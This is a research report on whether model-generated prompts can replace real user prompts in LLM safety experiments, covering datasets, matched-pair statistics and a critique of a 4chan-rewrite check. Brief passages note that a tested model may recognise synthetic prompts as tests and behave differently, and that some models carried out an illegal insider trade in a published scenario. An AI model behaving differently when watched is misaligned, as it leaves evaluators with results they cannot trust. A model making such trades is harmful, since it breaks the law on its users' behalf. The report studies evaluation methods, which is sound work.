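# Whether synthetic prompts can stand in for real user prompts in safety experiments

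## Real prompts, synthetic prompts and what it means to swap them

A large language model is a program that responds to text with text, and the text a user sends it is called a prompt. Safety researchers study these models by sending them prompts and grading the responses. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people who write about self-harm. The same model may refuse one wording and comply with another, so the study needs several hundred prompts. Another language model can write that many in minutes. The researcher could instead look for messages that people really sent, but these are harder to find. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations between people and chatbots, and an automatic filter flagged only 863 of them for self-harm. Some of those flags will be for the chatbot's words rather than the user's.

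In this report, a real prompt is text that a person wrote for their own purposes, outside the experiment. A post on an internet forum counts as real, even though its writer was addressing other people. A synthetic prompt is text that a language model or a template produced to stand in for a real prompt. Prompts that a researcher or a paid tester writes by hand for the experiment fit neither definition, and many published safety benchmarks consist of them.

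The measurement depends on the behaviour under study. Some studies record whether the model refuses. Many record the harmful-response rate, the share of prompts that the model answers with something a grader marks as harmful. Others measure sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user or flattery. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as sycophantic agreement when the model repeats a user's false claim even though it gives the right answer when asked neutrally.

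The grader may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or a second language model acting as judge, and the choice affects the results. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) ran two toxicity classifiers over the same user messages. One flagged 8.12% of the messages and the other 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) had a model judge rate the same health and financial advice with and without a profile of the person asking. Showing the judge the profile lowered the score for highly vulnerable users from 5 to 3 on a seven-point scale. A comparison of real and synthetic prompts means little unless the same grader scores both with the same information.

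### Where real prompts come from

WildChat is a public dataset of real conversations with ChatGPT models. Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots online, one running on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4, and let anyone use them for free without an account. In return, users agreed twice, on an opening screen and in a pop-up window, that the researchers could publish what they typed. The original release contains just over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and a later version runs to July 2025. The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M date from April to August 2023. Its users could try 25 models on a website, sometimes two at a time without knowing which was which, and they gave consent by accepting the terms of use.

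Forums are the other common source. Kempermann and colleagues gathered 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money. They had GPT-4o condense the posts into general questions that anyone might ask, and tested the models on those questions instead of the posts. The prompts were therefore synthetic, though their topics came from real people. The team acknowledges that using a model in the pipeline may introduce biases.

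None of these sources is a neutral sample of what people ask. Everyone in WildChat agreed to have their conversations published, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the site's host, the developer platform Hugging Face, drew mostly people in IT and that anonymity drew people with something to hide. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that free access may have attracted poorer users and users in countries where ChatGPT is banned, but still calls WildChat probably the best public dataset. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, measure the skew by comparing WildChat with about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users of each service, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Copilot conversations, and programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%.

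Some of the traffic was automated. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes large groups of near-identical automated requests in WildChat, and keeps at most five prompts with the same first hundred characters to reduce them. LMSYS-Chat-1M also has scripted batches, and many of its real prompts come from people testing a chatbot. Zheng and colleagues describe most of its users as hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats its conversations as evaluation sessions, with many adversarial and explicit prompts near the start.

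The age of logged data is easier to fix, but only partly. The logged responses come from models long since replaced, so *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) took 14,727 prompts from WildChat, discarded the old responses and generated new ones with nine models. The prompts themselves are still old, and users' habits change. Hicke and Tomlinson found that simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Copilot tasks within six months of 2024, mainly because new users arrived with different habits.

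Public prompts can also end up in training data. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open family of language models, reports that fine-tuning included WildChat conversations and that leaving them out caused a small loss on most skills. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) lists the safety datasets WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix in the same training mix. A model that refuses a prompt it was trained on may have learned little beyond that prompt. Searching for exact copies does not solve this, because prompts can reappear in altered form. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on a pair of open models, describes benchmark prompts that turned up in collections of training prompts in other languages and sometimes with changed numbers, including a travel puzzle set at 50 metres instead of 500. The developers caught those cases before training, but other developers may not check.

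### Why researchers generate prompts instead

People who use synthetic data give practical reasons for it. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 practitioners and 10 specialists in responsible AI between May and August 2024. One practitioner cited privacy law, explaining that the company had to delete real customer feedback after 30 days but did not have to delete a synthetic version. Another pointed to the time saved, since a cybersecurity expert might spend up to 45 minutes with a system to obtain a single adversarial example. A third, who was building a test for hate speech, found that the public datasets over-represented some identity groups and hoped to correct this with synthetic data.

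Public data raises privacy concerns too. WildChat's users consented, and its creators masked names, phone numbers and similar details, but *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) warns that the conversations often still contain personal or identifiable information.

The other attraction of synthetic prompts is that they are new. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to safety testing for companies that build on language models, cautions that models may have been trained on open benchmarks. A prompt generated after a model was trained cannot appear word for word in its training data, but close variants can, as the translated puzzles show. A generator asked for variations on well-known prompts will produce many such variants.

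Kapania and colleagues found that teams most often give a model a few hand-picked examples and ask for paraphrases, or fix a template and let the model fill it in. Others have the model adopt a persona and write more freely. Teams mostly check the output by scrolling through it to see whether it looks right.

A study of chatbots for emotional support shows the whole procedure on a small scale. In *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, Lalwani and Salam (2026) tested whether instructing a model to be warmer makes it less safe. They had Gemini 3 Pro write 40 candidate messages in each of four areas (stress at work or university, eating and body image, loneliness, substance use). One author removed near-duplicates and unrealistic cases, and both then selected 20 messages per area. Six models answered all 80 messages under three system prompts, the standing instructions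 a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. One was empty, one asked for a supportive companion, and one asked the model to validate the user's feelings strongly. GPT-4o scored the 1,440 responses from 0 to 2 on six dimensions, and its scores agreed reasonably well with human ratings of a tenth of the responses.

The mildly supportive prompt did no measurable damage to safety, but the strongly validating one lowered the average score for avoiding harmful endorsement from 1.44 with no system prompt to 1.06, and the score for pointing users to human help from 1.26 to 0.75. Four of the six models accounted for most of the drop, while Claude and MiniMax stayed safe throughout. Real logs could hardly have supplied this design, because no user sends the same message to six models under three sets of instructions. The 80 inputs could have been real messages, but we don't know whether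 they would have given the same result.

Being able to vary one thing at a time is a stronger reason to use synthetic prompts in research on models' internal mechanisms. Vennemeyer and colleagues wrote templated questions about arithmetic and simple facts, such as one where a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks the model what it thinks. They varied separately whether the user's claim was true and whether the response contained praise. In real conversations the two are hard to separate, and there is often no agreed right answer. The researchers call their synthetic data a "diagnostic tool" for finding internal mechanisms, and they also checked the findings on two benchmarks that are more natural, one of which consists of multi-turn conversations.

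*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) also uses matched synthetic prompts to reduce confounding, and repeats its analysis on other datasets to show that the synthetic design did not produce the result. But its sycophancy dataset is synthetic too, and its jailbreak dataset (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) comes from existing benchmarks. Repeating the analysis makes it less likely that one template explains the result, but does not add messages from people who wanted something for themselves.

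### What generated prompts may lack

Zhao and colleagues note that real users' prompts frequently leave out what the user wants, switch language halfway or change the subject between turns; one reads, in full, "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". Lalwani and Salam, by contrast, told the generator to describe a clearly unhealthy behaviour in each message, in one to four sentences and with enough context that nobody could take it for normal. This makes grading easier but removes the cases in which a model has to work out that something is wrong. A model could do well on all 80 messages and still miss the problem when a real user mentions their drinking in passing.

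Synthetic prompt sets may also be unrepresentative as a whole. Practitioners told Kapania and colleagues that they doubted synthetic data would follow the distribution of real data, and that it depicted small groups badly. One found that every response meant to probe different cultural stereotypes was about tacos, because a single example in the pipeline had outweighed the others. Another pointed out that average users do not ask how to make a bomb, and that the harm in ordinary queries is subtler, such as biased advice about colleagues. Safety-trained models may also refuse to write offensive prompts, so some teams use models without that training.

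The tested model may also recognise a tidy, self-contained synthetic prompt as a test and behave better, or just differently, than it would in real use.

These objections matter more for some studies than for others, and defenders of synthetic prompts need different things from them. The support-chatbot study's conclusion requires the warmer instructions to do similar damage on real messages. A company that wants to know how many of its customers will receive harmful advice needs much more from synthetic prompts.

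### Three claims in one phrase

"Synthetic prompts can stand in for real ones" can mean three things. The rate claim is that a behaviour occurs at the same rate with both kinds of prompt. The ranking claim is that models rank in the same order with both, from safest to least safe. The effect claim is that changing something in the experiment, such as the system prompt, changes behaviour by the same amount with both.

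This example uses invented numbers to show how they can differ. A team tests models A and B under a plain and a warm system prompt. The table gives harmful-response rates on real prompts and on three synthetic sets that the team might have generated.

| Model and system prompt | Real prompts | Synthetic set P | Synthetic set Q | Synthetic set R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 10% | 30% | 13% | 10% |
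| A, warm | 20% | 40% | 23% | 12% |
| B, plain | 14% | 34% | 12% | 14% |
| B, warm | 24% | 44% | 22% | 16% |

On real prompts A is safer than B, and the warm system prompt adds ten percentage points to either model's rate. Set P gets every rate wrong by twenty points. Even so, it ranks the models correctly and finds the ten-point effect, so a team that cares only about the system prompt loses nothing by using it. (It would lose something if it reported ratios: on real prompts warmth doubles A's rate, while on set P it raises the rate by a third.)

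Set Q gives the wrong model as the safer one, though it otherwise looks much better. No figure in it is off by more than three points, and it recovers the effect exactly. But when two models are close, an error too small to matter for the rate is enough to reverse their order.

Set R is the most likely to mislead, because it matches the real rates exactly under the plain system prompt and ranks the models correctly under both. A team that validated its synthetic prompts under the plain system prompt alone would find no difference, then test warmth and report an effect of two points when the true effect is ten. Exact agreement in every row would guarantee the correct ranking and effect, but agreement in only some rows, or approximate agreement in all of them, guarantees neither.

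Published studies depend on these claims to different degrees. Lalwani and Salam's main result depends on the effect claim, and their advice to choose models that stay safe under warm instructions depends on the effect differing between models in the same way on real messages. Vennemeyer and colleagues don't rely on the rate claim. They balanced true and false user claims and kept only questions the model could answer, so the baseline of roughly 50% genuine agreement and almost no sycophantic agreement reflects how they built the dataset.

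Real prompts alone do not establish the rate claim either. Zheng and colleagues built a safety benchmark from 50 real jailbreak conversations, the top five attempts against each of ten models. The attempts succeeded 16% of the time against Llama-2-13B-chat and 74% of the time against Alpaca-13B. Those figures may well rank the two models correctly, but 16% is not a good estimate of how often ordinary harmful requests to Llama would succeed, because the researchers chose the attempts for their strength.

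## How matched pairs are made and run

Researchers often use matched pairs to test whether a model treats synthetic prompts like real ones. Each pair consists of a real prompt and a synthetic one made to share its topic, meaning or context. Suppose a team has several thousand forum posts in which people mention their drinking, and wants to know whether a chatbot encourages drinking equally often when a machine wrote the post.

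### The procedure

The team removes duplicates and automated messages, then draws a random sample of, say, 200 posts. Picking the most suitable posts by hand would limit the result to posts like those. Sometimes there are too few real items to sample from. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, needed prompts on six political topics, sorted by the user's purpose and stance. The public chat logs contained only four prompts about the recent conflict between Iran and the US and Israel, and only 7 of the 54 combinations of topic, purpose and stance had more than 50 prompts.

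Next, the team makes a synthetic counterpart for each post. A person or another model checks for counterparts that change the post's meaning, copy its wording almost exactly, or contain only a refusal from the generator.

The team sends both items to the tested model in separate conversations, with the same system prompt and the same settings, including temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The server can also affect the results. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found that behaviour scores for the same unmodified model varied by up to about three percentage points between server instances. A team that runs all its real posts on one server and all its synthetic posts on another could mistake this variation for an effect of the prompts.

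The grader should not know which responses answer real posts, so the team shuffles the responses and removes the labels. This works well if the grader can judge a response without reading the post, but a grader who has to read the post may guess from the writing whether it is real.

Finally, the team scores each response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, then subtracts the synthetic item's score from the real item's in each pair. The average of these differences equals the harmful-response rate for real items minus the rate for synthetic items. Pairs in which only one item got a harmful response are called discordant pairs.

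### Why pairing reduces noise

Some posts are more likely than others to draw a harmful response. If the team compared 200 real posts with 200 unrelated synthetic ones, either set might contain more of the difficult posts by chance. In a matched pair, both items should be about equally difficult, so much of this variation disappears when the team subtracts one score from the other. If a is the score for the real item and b the score for the synthetic one, then

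Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b)

The variance, Var, measures how much scores spread around their average. The covariance, Cov, measures how much the two scores in a pair rise and fall together, and is zero for unrelated items.

In an invented result for the 200 pairs, the chatbot responds harmfully to both posts in 28 pairs, to only the real post in 12, to only the synthetic post in 12, and to neither in 148. Each kind of post has a harmful-response rate of 20% and a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The covariance is the share of pairs with two harmful responses minus the product of the two rates, or 0.14 − 0.04 = 0.10. The variance of the difference is 0.16 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.12, compared with 0.32 for unrelated posts. Dividing each variance by 200 and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the average difference, which is 2.4 percentage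 points with pairing and 4.0 without. To reach 2.4 points without pairing, the team would need about 530 posts of each kind.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same calculation for comparing two models on one set of questions, with an example where pairing cuts the variance from 1/6 to 1/9. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the variance of the difference can fall to zero if the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated. But both papers compare two models on identical questions, while a comparison of real and synthetic prompts tests one model on different questions. The benefit of pairing then depends on whether the synthetic counterpart keeps whatever made the original difficult. If it doesn't, the covariance is close to zero and pairing reduces the variance by almost nothing.

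### Four ways to make the counterpart

| Counterpart | What stays the same | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite of the real item | Facts, request, usually the order of details | Wording, spelling, tone |
| New text written from a summary | Whatever is in the summary | All other details, length, wording, how much the writer leaves unsaid |
| New user turn in a real conversation | All earlier messages on both sides | The user's next message |
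| Same task for a person and a simulated user | Task and instructions | Everything the two of them write |

Rewriting real messages gives the closest pairs, and researchers have compared 184 forum posts with machine rewrites. But a rewrite gets its realism from its source. If someone mentions six beers a night in the middle of a complaint about their landlord, the rewrite will probably keep the landlord, while a model inventing a message about drinking might never include one. Even perfect agreement between posts and rewrites would therefore be little evidence that Lalwani and Salam's results hold for real users, because their 80 support messages were not rewritten from real ones.

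To generate from a summary, the team has a model condense the post into a description, such as "a man asks whether drinking every night after work is normal". A model that has not seen the post then writes a new message from the description. This method is closer to how teams usually produce synthetic prompts, but it loses any detail the summary leaves out.

Chalkidis matched prompts more loosely. Claude Opus 4.8 was given a description of the topic, the possible purposes and the possible stances, along with 20 real prompts as examples, and wrote new prompts for every combination. The real and synthetic prompts shared these three labels rather than a common source. Two people then tried to work out the labels from the prompts alone. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the intended stance was 0.97 for synthetic prompts and 0.84 for real ones. For the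 intended purpose, it was 0.82 and 0.49. The synthetic prompts therefore expressed their labels more clearly, which could easily change the result of a sycophancy study, because a model has to detect an opinion before it can agree with it.

To match a single turn in a real conversation, the team cuts the log just before one of the user's messages and has a simulated user, a language model that writes the user's side, write a replacement. The real and simulated messages then have identical context. The comparison works for only one turn, because no real user has replied to the tested model's response.

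The loosest pairs come from giving a person and a simulated user the same task. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) did this with first-click tests, in which participants look at a screen and choose where they would click first. Text that people write for such a study does not count as a real prompt.

Sharing a task may also do little to make two answers correlate. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic details of real survey respondents and asked them to predict each person's answers. On questions from the World Values Survey, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a simple table of the most common answers among similar people. The models were much better at reproducing the overall spread of answers, at least when they were asked for probabilities and gave usable output. Pairing each person with their simulated version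 would therefore remove little noise, even where the two groups' answers have a similar overall spread.

### How a comparison can go wrong

Dropping pairs after generation changes the sample. Suppose the generator refuses to rewrite the 40 most explicit of 200 posts. If the team drops those pairs, the two sides stay balanced, but the result covers only the 160 milder posts. A reviewer who rejects rewrites that don't sound right has a similar effect, because this tends to remove the posts that are hardest to imitate. The team would then find close agreement partly because it removed the pairs most likely to show a difference.

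Chen and colleagues show how much such exclusions can matter. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for probabilities on questions from an American survey, 57% of its output was unusable. Its accuracy was 51% on the usable answers but 22% when unusable ones counted as failures. A team working with pairs can at least run the real posts whose counterparts it dropped and report their harmful-response rate separately. If that rate is much higher than for the other real posts, the filter has removed the difficult cases.

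Excluding responses causes the same problem. Chalkidis left out refusals, which made up 5% of responses to templated prompts and 2% of responses to prompts written by a language model. That is sensible when measuring political leaning, but in a safety study the refusals may be the main result.

The judge's scores may also depend on style. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out if they are the same on both sides of a comparison. This is plausible when the judge scores answers to the same questions before and after further training, but less so when one set of prompts is chatty and misspelt and the other is tidy, because the responses may differ in style too. In Chalkidis's study, three judge models agreed less about responses to model-written prompts than to templated ones (0.82 against 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). Chalkidis suggests that the model-written prompts drew more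 hedged responses, which are harder to score. A team can check for this by having people grade some responses from each source and comparing the judge's error rates.

Some teams make several rewrites of each post to get more data. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question but treated all six as one unit in the statistics, since answers to them tend to be correlated. By the same reasoning, six rewrites of each of 30 posts are not 180 independent pairs.

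If the real item was in the model's training data, a difference within the pair could come from the model having seen it before. This may make the model look safer than it is, or less safe.

### How much wording alone can change

Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* tested 200 rewordings of an insider trading scenario that other researchers had published in November 2023. Fifty were much shorter than the original, fifty slightly shorter, fifty slightly longer and fifty much longer. The study ran every version 100 times on each model and counted how often the model made the illegal trade instead of refusing.

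Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. Qwen 3 made the trade in about 31% of runs with the original wording and at similar rates with rewordings of similar length. It almost never did so with the much shorter rewordings. Llama 3.3 made the trade in over 85% of runs with the original and in almost none with the much shorter versions. Chance cannot explain gaps this large, because the standard error of a 31% rate over 100 runs is about five points.

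The cause is less certain. Aithos suspects that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 met the scenario in training. But some older models whose training data ended before the scenario came out also did worse on the original wording, so that wording may itself draw out the behaviour. The rewrite is also much shorter, and some of the details it leaves out may have mattered. Researchers wrote the original, so the experiment does not compare real prompts with synthetic ones. It does show that a single rewrite of a single prompt can give almost any result, depending on the model and the rewrite.

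Results also vary between runs of the same prompt. If a model responds harmfully to a prompt with probability p, two runs of that prompt will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). When p is 0.5, half of all pairs of runs will disagree. Any comparison of real and synthetic prompts will therefore include some discordant pairs caused by this variation rather than by differences between the prompts, and their share of all pairs is the noise floor.

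Chen and colleagues measured this floor for survey answers. When they ran the same prompt twice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 1.1% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2.6%. Reversing the order of the answer options changed 9.8% of Sonnet's answers and 10.8% of Haiku's, and turning the respondent's profile from a list into a sentence changed about 9%. These changes can partly cancel out in an average. Reversing the options changed more than a tenth of Haiku's answers but raised its accuracy only from 58.7% to 60.6%.

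A noise floor measured on one-letter survey answers may not hold for long responses about self-harm or drinking, so each study has to measure its own. Kaplan asked 40 versions of two models the same 180 questions twice, to see whether they would take more resources or power than a task needed. The two rounds typically differed by about three percentage points. When the scoring program scored the same answers again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, so most of the noise came from the models.

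The equivalent control for matched pairs is to run every real item twice. In the invented example, 24 of the 200 pairs were discordant. If two runs of the real posts disagree in 20 cases, the rewrites have added little disagreement. If they disagree in only 4, the rewrites have changed the outcome for many posts, even though the overall rate is 20% for both real and rewritten posts.

Comparing real items with human paraphrases tests whether rewording alone causes the difference. A person rewrites each post under the same instructions as the model, and the team runs the paraphrases in the same way. If the human paraphrases also produce about 24 discordant pairs, rewording has this effect whether a person or a model does it. If they produce only 6, something about the model's writing is responsible. Without both controls, a team that finds a difference cannot tell whether it comes from randomness,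 rewording or the synthetic text itself.

### Similar text and similar behaviour

Many validations of synthetic prompts compare their text with that of real prompts, without running the prompts through the tested model. One common method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts, with similar numbers for similar meanings. Fawzi, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *SCRIBE*, needed questions that students might ask about automated feedback on their online courses. They collected real questions from 28 postgraduates, had GPT-4o write about 7,000 more, and compared the embeddings of 76 generated questions with those of the students' questions. The difference was not significant (p = 0.229), while both sets differed sharply from random questions taken from a reading-comprehension dataset. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that the generated questions closely match the real ones.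 But the test used embeddings reduced to two dimensions, which discards most of their information, and almost any question about course feedback would differ from random reading questions.

They also checked length, and removed generated questions that were shorter or longer than the students' before making the other comparisons. This makes the final dataset more realistic, but because of the filter, matching lengths are not evidence that the generator got length right. Without a filter, differences in style can be easy to find. In *What Would GPT Click*, simulated participants' written answers scored 54 for readability and real participants' answers scored 67, where higher means easier to read. The simulated answers also varied less in meaning (0.70 against 0.76).

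Researchers can also ask people how plausible the prompts are. Chalkidis showed three people 120 sets of three prompts, one real, one templated and one written by a language model, and asked them to rank the prompts in each set by how likely a real person was to type them. The raters did not know that the prompts came from three sources, and none of the real prompts they saw had served as examples for the generator. Real prompts had an average rank of 1.25, model-written prompts 1.26 and templated prompts 1.53, where 1 is best and ties were allowed. The near-tie between real and model-written prompts is encouraging, but the raters agreed only weakly with one another (0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1), so they could have missed a modest difference.

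A model may respond differently to two texts that people find equally plausible. It may also respond identically to texts that look nothing alike, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the 200 rewordings, so the only way to find out is to run them. Chalkidis ran 2,700 templated and 2,700 model-written prompts, and had judge models score each response from −2 to 2 between opposing political positions. On prompts meant to be neutral, GPT 5.4 mini's average position differed by 0.42 points between the two kinds. One of the largest gaps was on neutral requests for information about climate change, where its responses leaned towards urgent action by 1.63 points with templated prompts and by 0.39 with model-written ones. Chalkidis attributes this mainly to the templates' phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which the model seems to have interpreted as a claim that the problem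 is serious.

Chalkidis left real prompts out of this part of the study because they were too scarce and too one-sided. This part therefore shows that the way researchers construct prompts can change the result, but not whether the model-written prompts give the same result as real ones would.

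## A published check: 184 forum posts and their machine rewrites

The comparison of 184 forum posts with machine rewrites comes from an appendix to *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines what a model does when a user asks it to do an ordinary task, such as translation, with a harmful text. The ethics code of one international translators' association requires human translators to refuse work that could harm the public, and the team wanted to know whether language models refuse too.

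They needed a lot of harmful text for this, so they had CatMacaroni write it. CatMacaroni is an "uncensored" language model, meaning its developers trained it to comply with any request. It wrote 100 questions in each of ten categories, including hate, self-harm and graphic violence. Two people cut these to 50 per category, and the model answered each question five times, with instructions to write as much like a human as possible. OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that flags text against the company's content rules, marked 1,357 of the 2,500 answers as harmful, and these became the dataset. Two annotators read a random 400 of them and, after discussing their disagreements, judged all 400 harmful.

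The team sent every text to nine models, once with each of nine instructions. Translating, polishing and summarising mostly rework the text. Extending it, explaining it or turning it into a story requires the model to add material. The last three tasks, such as writing posts on the same topic about an invented ethnic group, were meant to draw mainly on the model's existing knowledge. The Moderation API graded the responses. For each text the team counted how many of the nine tasks produced a harmful response, so a model's average can range from 0 to 9. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest average, 4.035, and Llama 3 the lowest, 0.178. Across the models, 51% of translations were harmful, compared with 7% of the posts written on the same topic.

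### The comparison with real posts

Chu and colleagues give practical reasons for using synthetic texts. Searching the web for harmful material takes time, and real material that covers several categories is scarce. They also thought it implausible that they could find harmful text that was not already in the models' training data.

To test whether this choice had affected their results, they took 200 posts from the anonymous forum 4chan that the Moderation API had flagged as harmful. Uncensored models rewrote the posts, keeping the meaning as close as possible. The API still flagged 184 of the rewrites, and the team dropped the other 16 pairs. The table gives the average scores for both versions and each model's score on the main study's 1,357 texts.

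| Model | Real posts | Rewrites | Real minus rewrite | Main dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4.905 | 4.972 | −0.067 | 3.942 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.102 | 4.100 | 0.002 | 4.035 |
| Vicuna | 4.101 | 4.005 | 0.096 | 3.868 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.266 | 3.199 | 0.067 | 3.195 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.181 | 3.095 | 0.086 | 3.498 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.900 | 1.922 | −0.022 | 1.905 |
| Gemma | 1.132 | 1.104 | 0.028 | 1.061 |
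| Llama 2 | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.000 | 0.680 |
| Llama 3 | 0.207 | 0.211 | −0.004 | 0.178 |

Chu and colleagues report "no significant differences" between the two versions and conclude that using synthetic data in their experiments is "proper". They do not name the test they used or give p-values, effect sizes, confidence intervals or any measure of how much the scores vary. They also do not break the results down by task or category.

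The averages are close. Vicuna has the largest gap, 0.096 tasks out of nine, or about one percentage point in its harmful-response rate. Five models score higher on the real posts and three score higher on the rewrites, but all nine rank in the same order on both.

But close averages can hide a lot of disagreement within pairs. Chu and colleagues don't report how much there was, so a reader can't tell how large a difference the 184 pairs could have missed.

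The averages themselves are also odd. Each text's score is a whole number, so a simple average over 184 texts must be a whole number divided by 184, but only three of the eighteen averages fit. Chu and colleagues describe the averages in their main results as weighted. They may have weighted these too, for example by category, but they don't explain the mismatch. If they did weight them, some posts count for more than others and the comparison rests on less data than 184 posts would suggest.

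The 16 dropped pairs probably matter less. A rewrite that the API did not flag would presumably have led to fewer harmful responses than the original post. If the real post drew two more harmful responses from Vicuna than the rewrite did in each of those pairs, including them would raise Vicuna's average difference from 0.10 to 0.25, which is still under three percentage points. The main study also discarded every generated text that the API did not flag, so checking only flagged rewrites is reasonable for its purposes, but the check would not help a team that uses rewrites without filtering them.

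### The study did not use rewrites

A more serious problem is that the main dataset contains no rewritten posts. A rewrite keeps the content that a person chose, but CatMacaroni made up its questions and then answered them. The check therefore tests whether machine wording changes the result when the content is human, while the main study uses text whose wording and content both came from a machine.

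The two sets of texts may also differ in length and subject, but Chu and colleagues don't give the posts' lengths or categories. The generated texts average about 311 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In the main dataset, 580 of the 1,357 texts are about self-harm, and many of those give instructions or advice. We don't know whether the 4chan sample included anything similar.

The last column of the table gives a rough comparison between the rewrites and the generated texts. For seven of the nine models, the two scores differ by no more than 0.14. Gemini 3 Pro, however, scores 0.40 higher on the generated texts, and Qwen3 scores 1.03 lower. Qwen3's gap is about fifteen times as large as its gap between real posts and rewrites. The ranking of the models also changes. Qwen3 is the most vulnerable model on the posts and their rewrites but comes second to GPT-3.5 Turbo on the main dataset,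 and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro swap places.

A different mix of categories could produce the same gaps, so this does not prove that the generated texts are unrealistic. In the main study, Qwen3's average was 1.723 for hate and 5.978 for graphic violence, so its overall score depends heavily on how many texts of each kind it received. To test their procedure, Chu and colleagues would have needed to compare the generated texts with real texts of the same category and similar length. Real data is scarce, so doing this for all ten categories would have been difficult, but they could have tried it for the few that forum posts cover well.

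### The same classifier chose the texts and graded the responses

Chu and colleagues used the Moderation API to select the 200 posts and filter the rewrites. They mention no other grader for the check, so the API presumably graded the responses too. Using the same API throughout makes the results for posts and rewrites more likely to agree, especially for tasks that rework the text. A translation or summary of a harmful post usually says much the same thing as the post, so whether the API flags it depends mainly on whether the model did the task and whether the API flags that content in the first place. The check includes only pairs in which the API flagged both versions, so the second factor is nearly the same for the post and its rewrite before any model responds. The check therefore mostly compares refusals, which Chu and colleagues do not report separately.

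The API also makes mistakes, and was right on about 80% of 600 responses that two people had labelled. If it is 80% accurate on both harmful and harmless responses, the measured difference between real posts and rewrites will be smaller than the true difference. A true difference of five percentage points would be measured as three, since 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3.

The API may also be less accurate on human-written text. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), which repeats an earlier evaluation of hate-speech detectors, found that the detectors performed much worse on human-written samples than on text from language models. Harmful posts that the API missed could not enter the 4chan sample. If those posts were subtler, or used slang that the API could not interpret, the sample leaves out the kind of human writing that would be hardest for a model to rewrite faithfully, and perhaps hardest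 for it to recognise as harmful.

In other experiments, which changed the length of the harmful text or its position in a longer document, Chu and colleagues had people label the responses. They found automatic graders too inaccurate for this, because such changes can alter the responses in ways that mislead a classifier. Rewriting a post can also alter its length and style, but they report no human grading for the 184-post check.

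### Training data and complete prompts

The tested models may have been trained on some of the 4chan posts, which are public. Chu and colleagues cite such overlap as a reason to avoid real data, so the posts are an awkward standard for judging the synthetic texts. If training on a post changes how a model responds to it, similar averages could result from two differences that cancel out. Otherwise, overlap is not a reason to prefer synthetic texts, though the scarcity of real ones still is.

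The posts were also only part of each prompt. The researchers added an instruction they had written, such as a request to explain the text with examples, and used the same one for the real post and its rewrite. A real user might explain why they wanted help with the post, or paste it in without comment. Because the check varies only the post and uses an artificial instruction in both versions, it can't support a claim about complete user prompts.

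Chu and colleagues accept part of this. They write that real requests involving harmful material may differ from theirs in tone, length, context and intent, and that readers should treat the absolute rates with caution. They argue that this does not affect their main conclusion, because they wanted to know whether models keep to ethical limits during ordinary tasks, not how often such cases occur.

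### What the real posts add

That defence works for the main finding, which the real posts strengthen. GPT-5.2 gave a harmful response in 36% of the tasks involving 4chan posts, so its behaviour cannot be a peculiarity of text that CatMacaroni wrote. The real posts also reproduce one of the study's more surprising results, that GPT-5.2 scored worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. The scores were 3.195 and 1.905 on the main dataset, and 3.266 and 1.900 on the real posts. Neither point depends on the rewrites, so running the 184 real posts was arguably more useful to this study than comparing them with synthetic versions.

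The comparison is most useful to teams that plan to rewrite real posts, perhaps to protect the writers' privacy. It suggests that rewriting may change average scores very little, at least for posts that a classifier readily flags.

The published check offers much less support for the study's findings about what makes models safer. Chu and colleagues found, for example, that telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to check a text before translating it cut the share of harmful translations from 100% to 28%. They tested this on 94 synthetic hate texts and did not repeat it on real posts. Because the published check used only one set of instructions, it cannot establish the effect of changing them. It also reports only overall averages, so it cannot confirm the study's comparisons between categories or between tasks.

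### Similar checks in other papers

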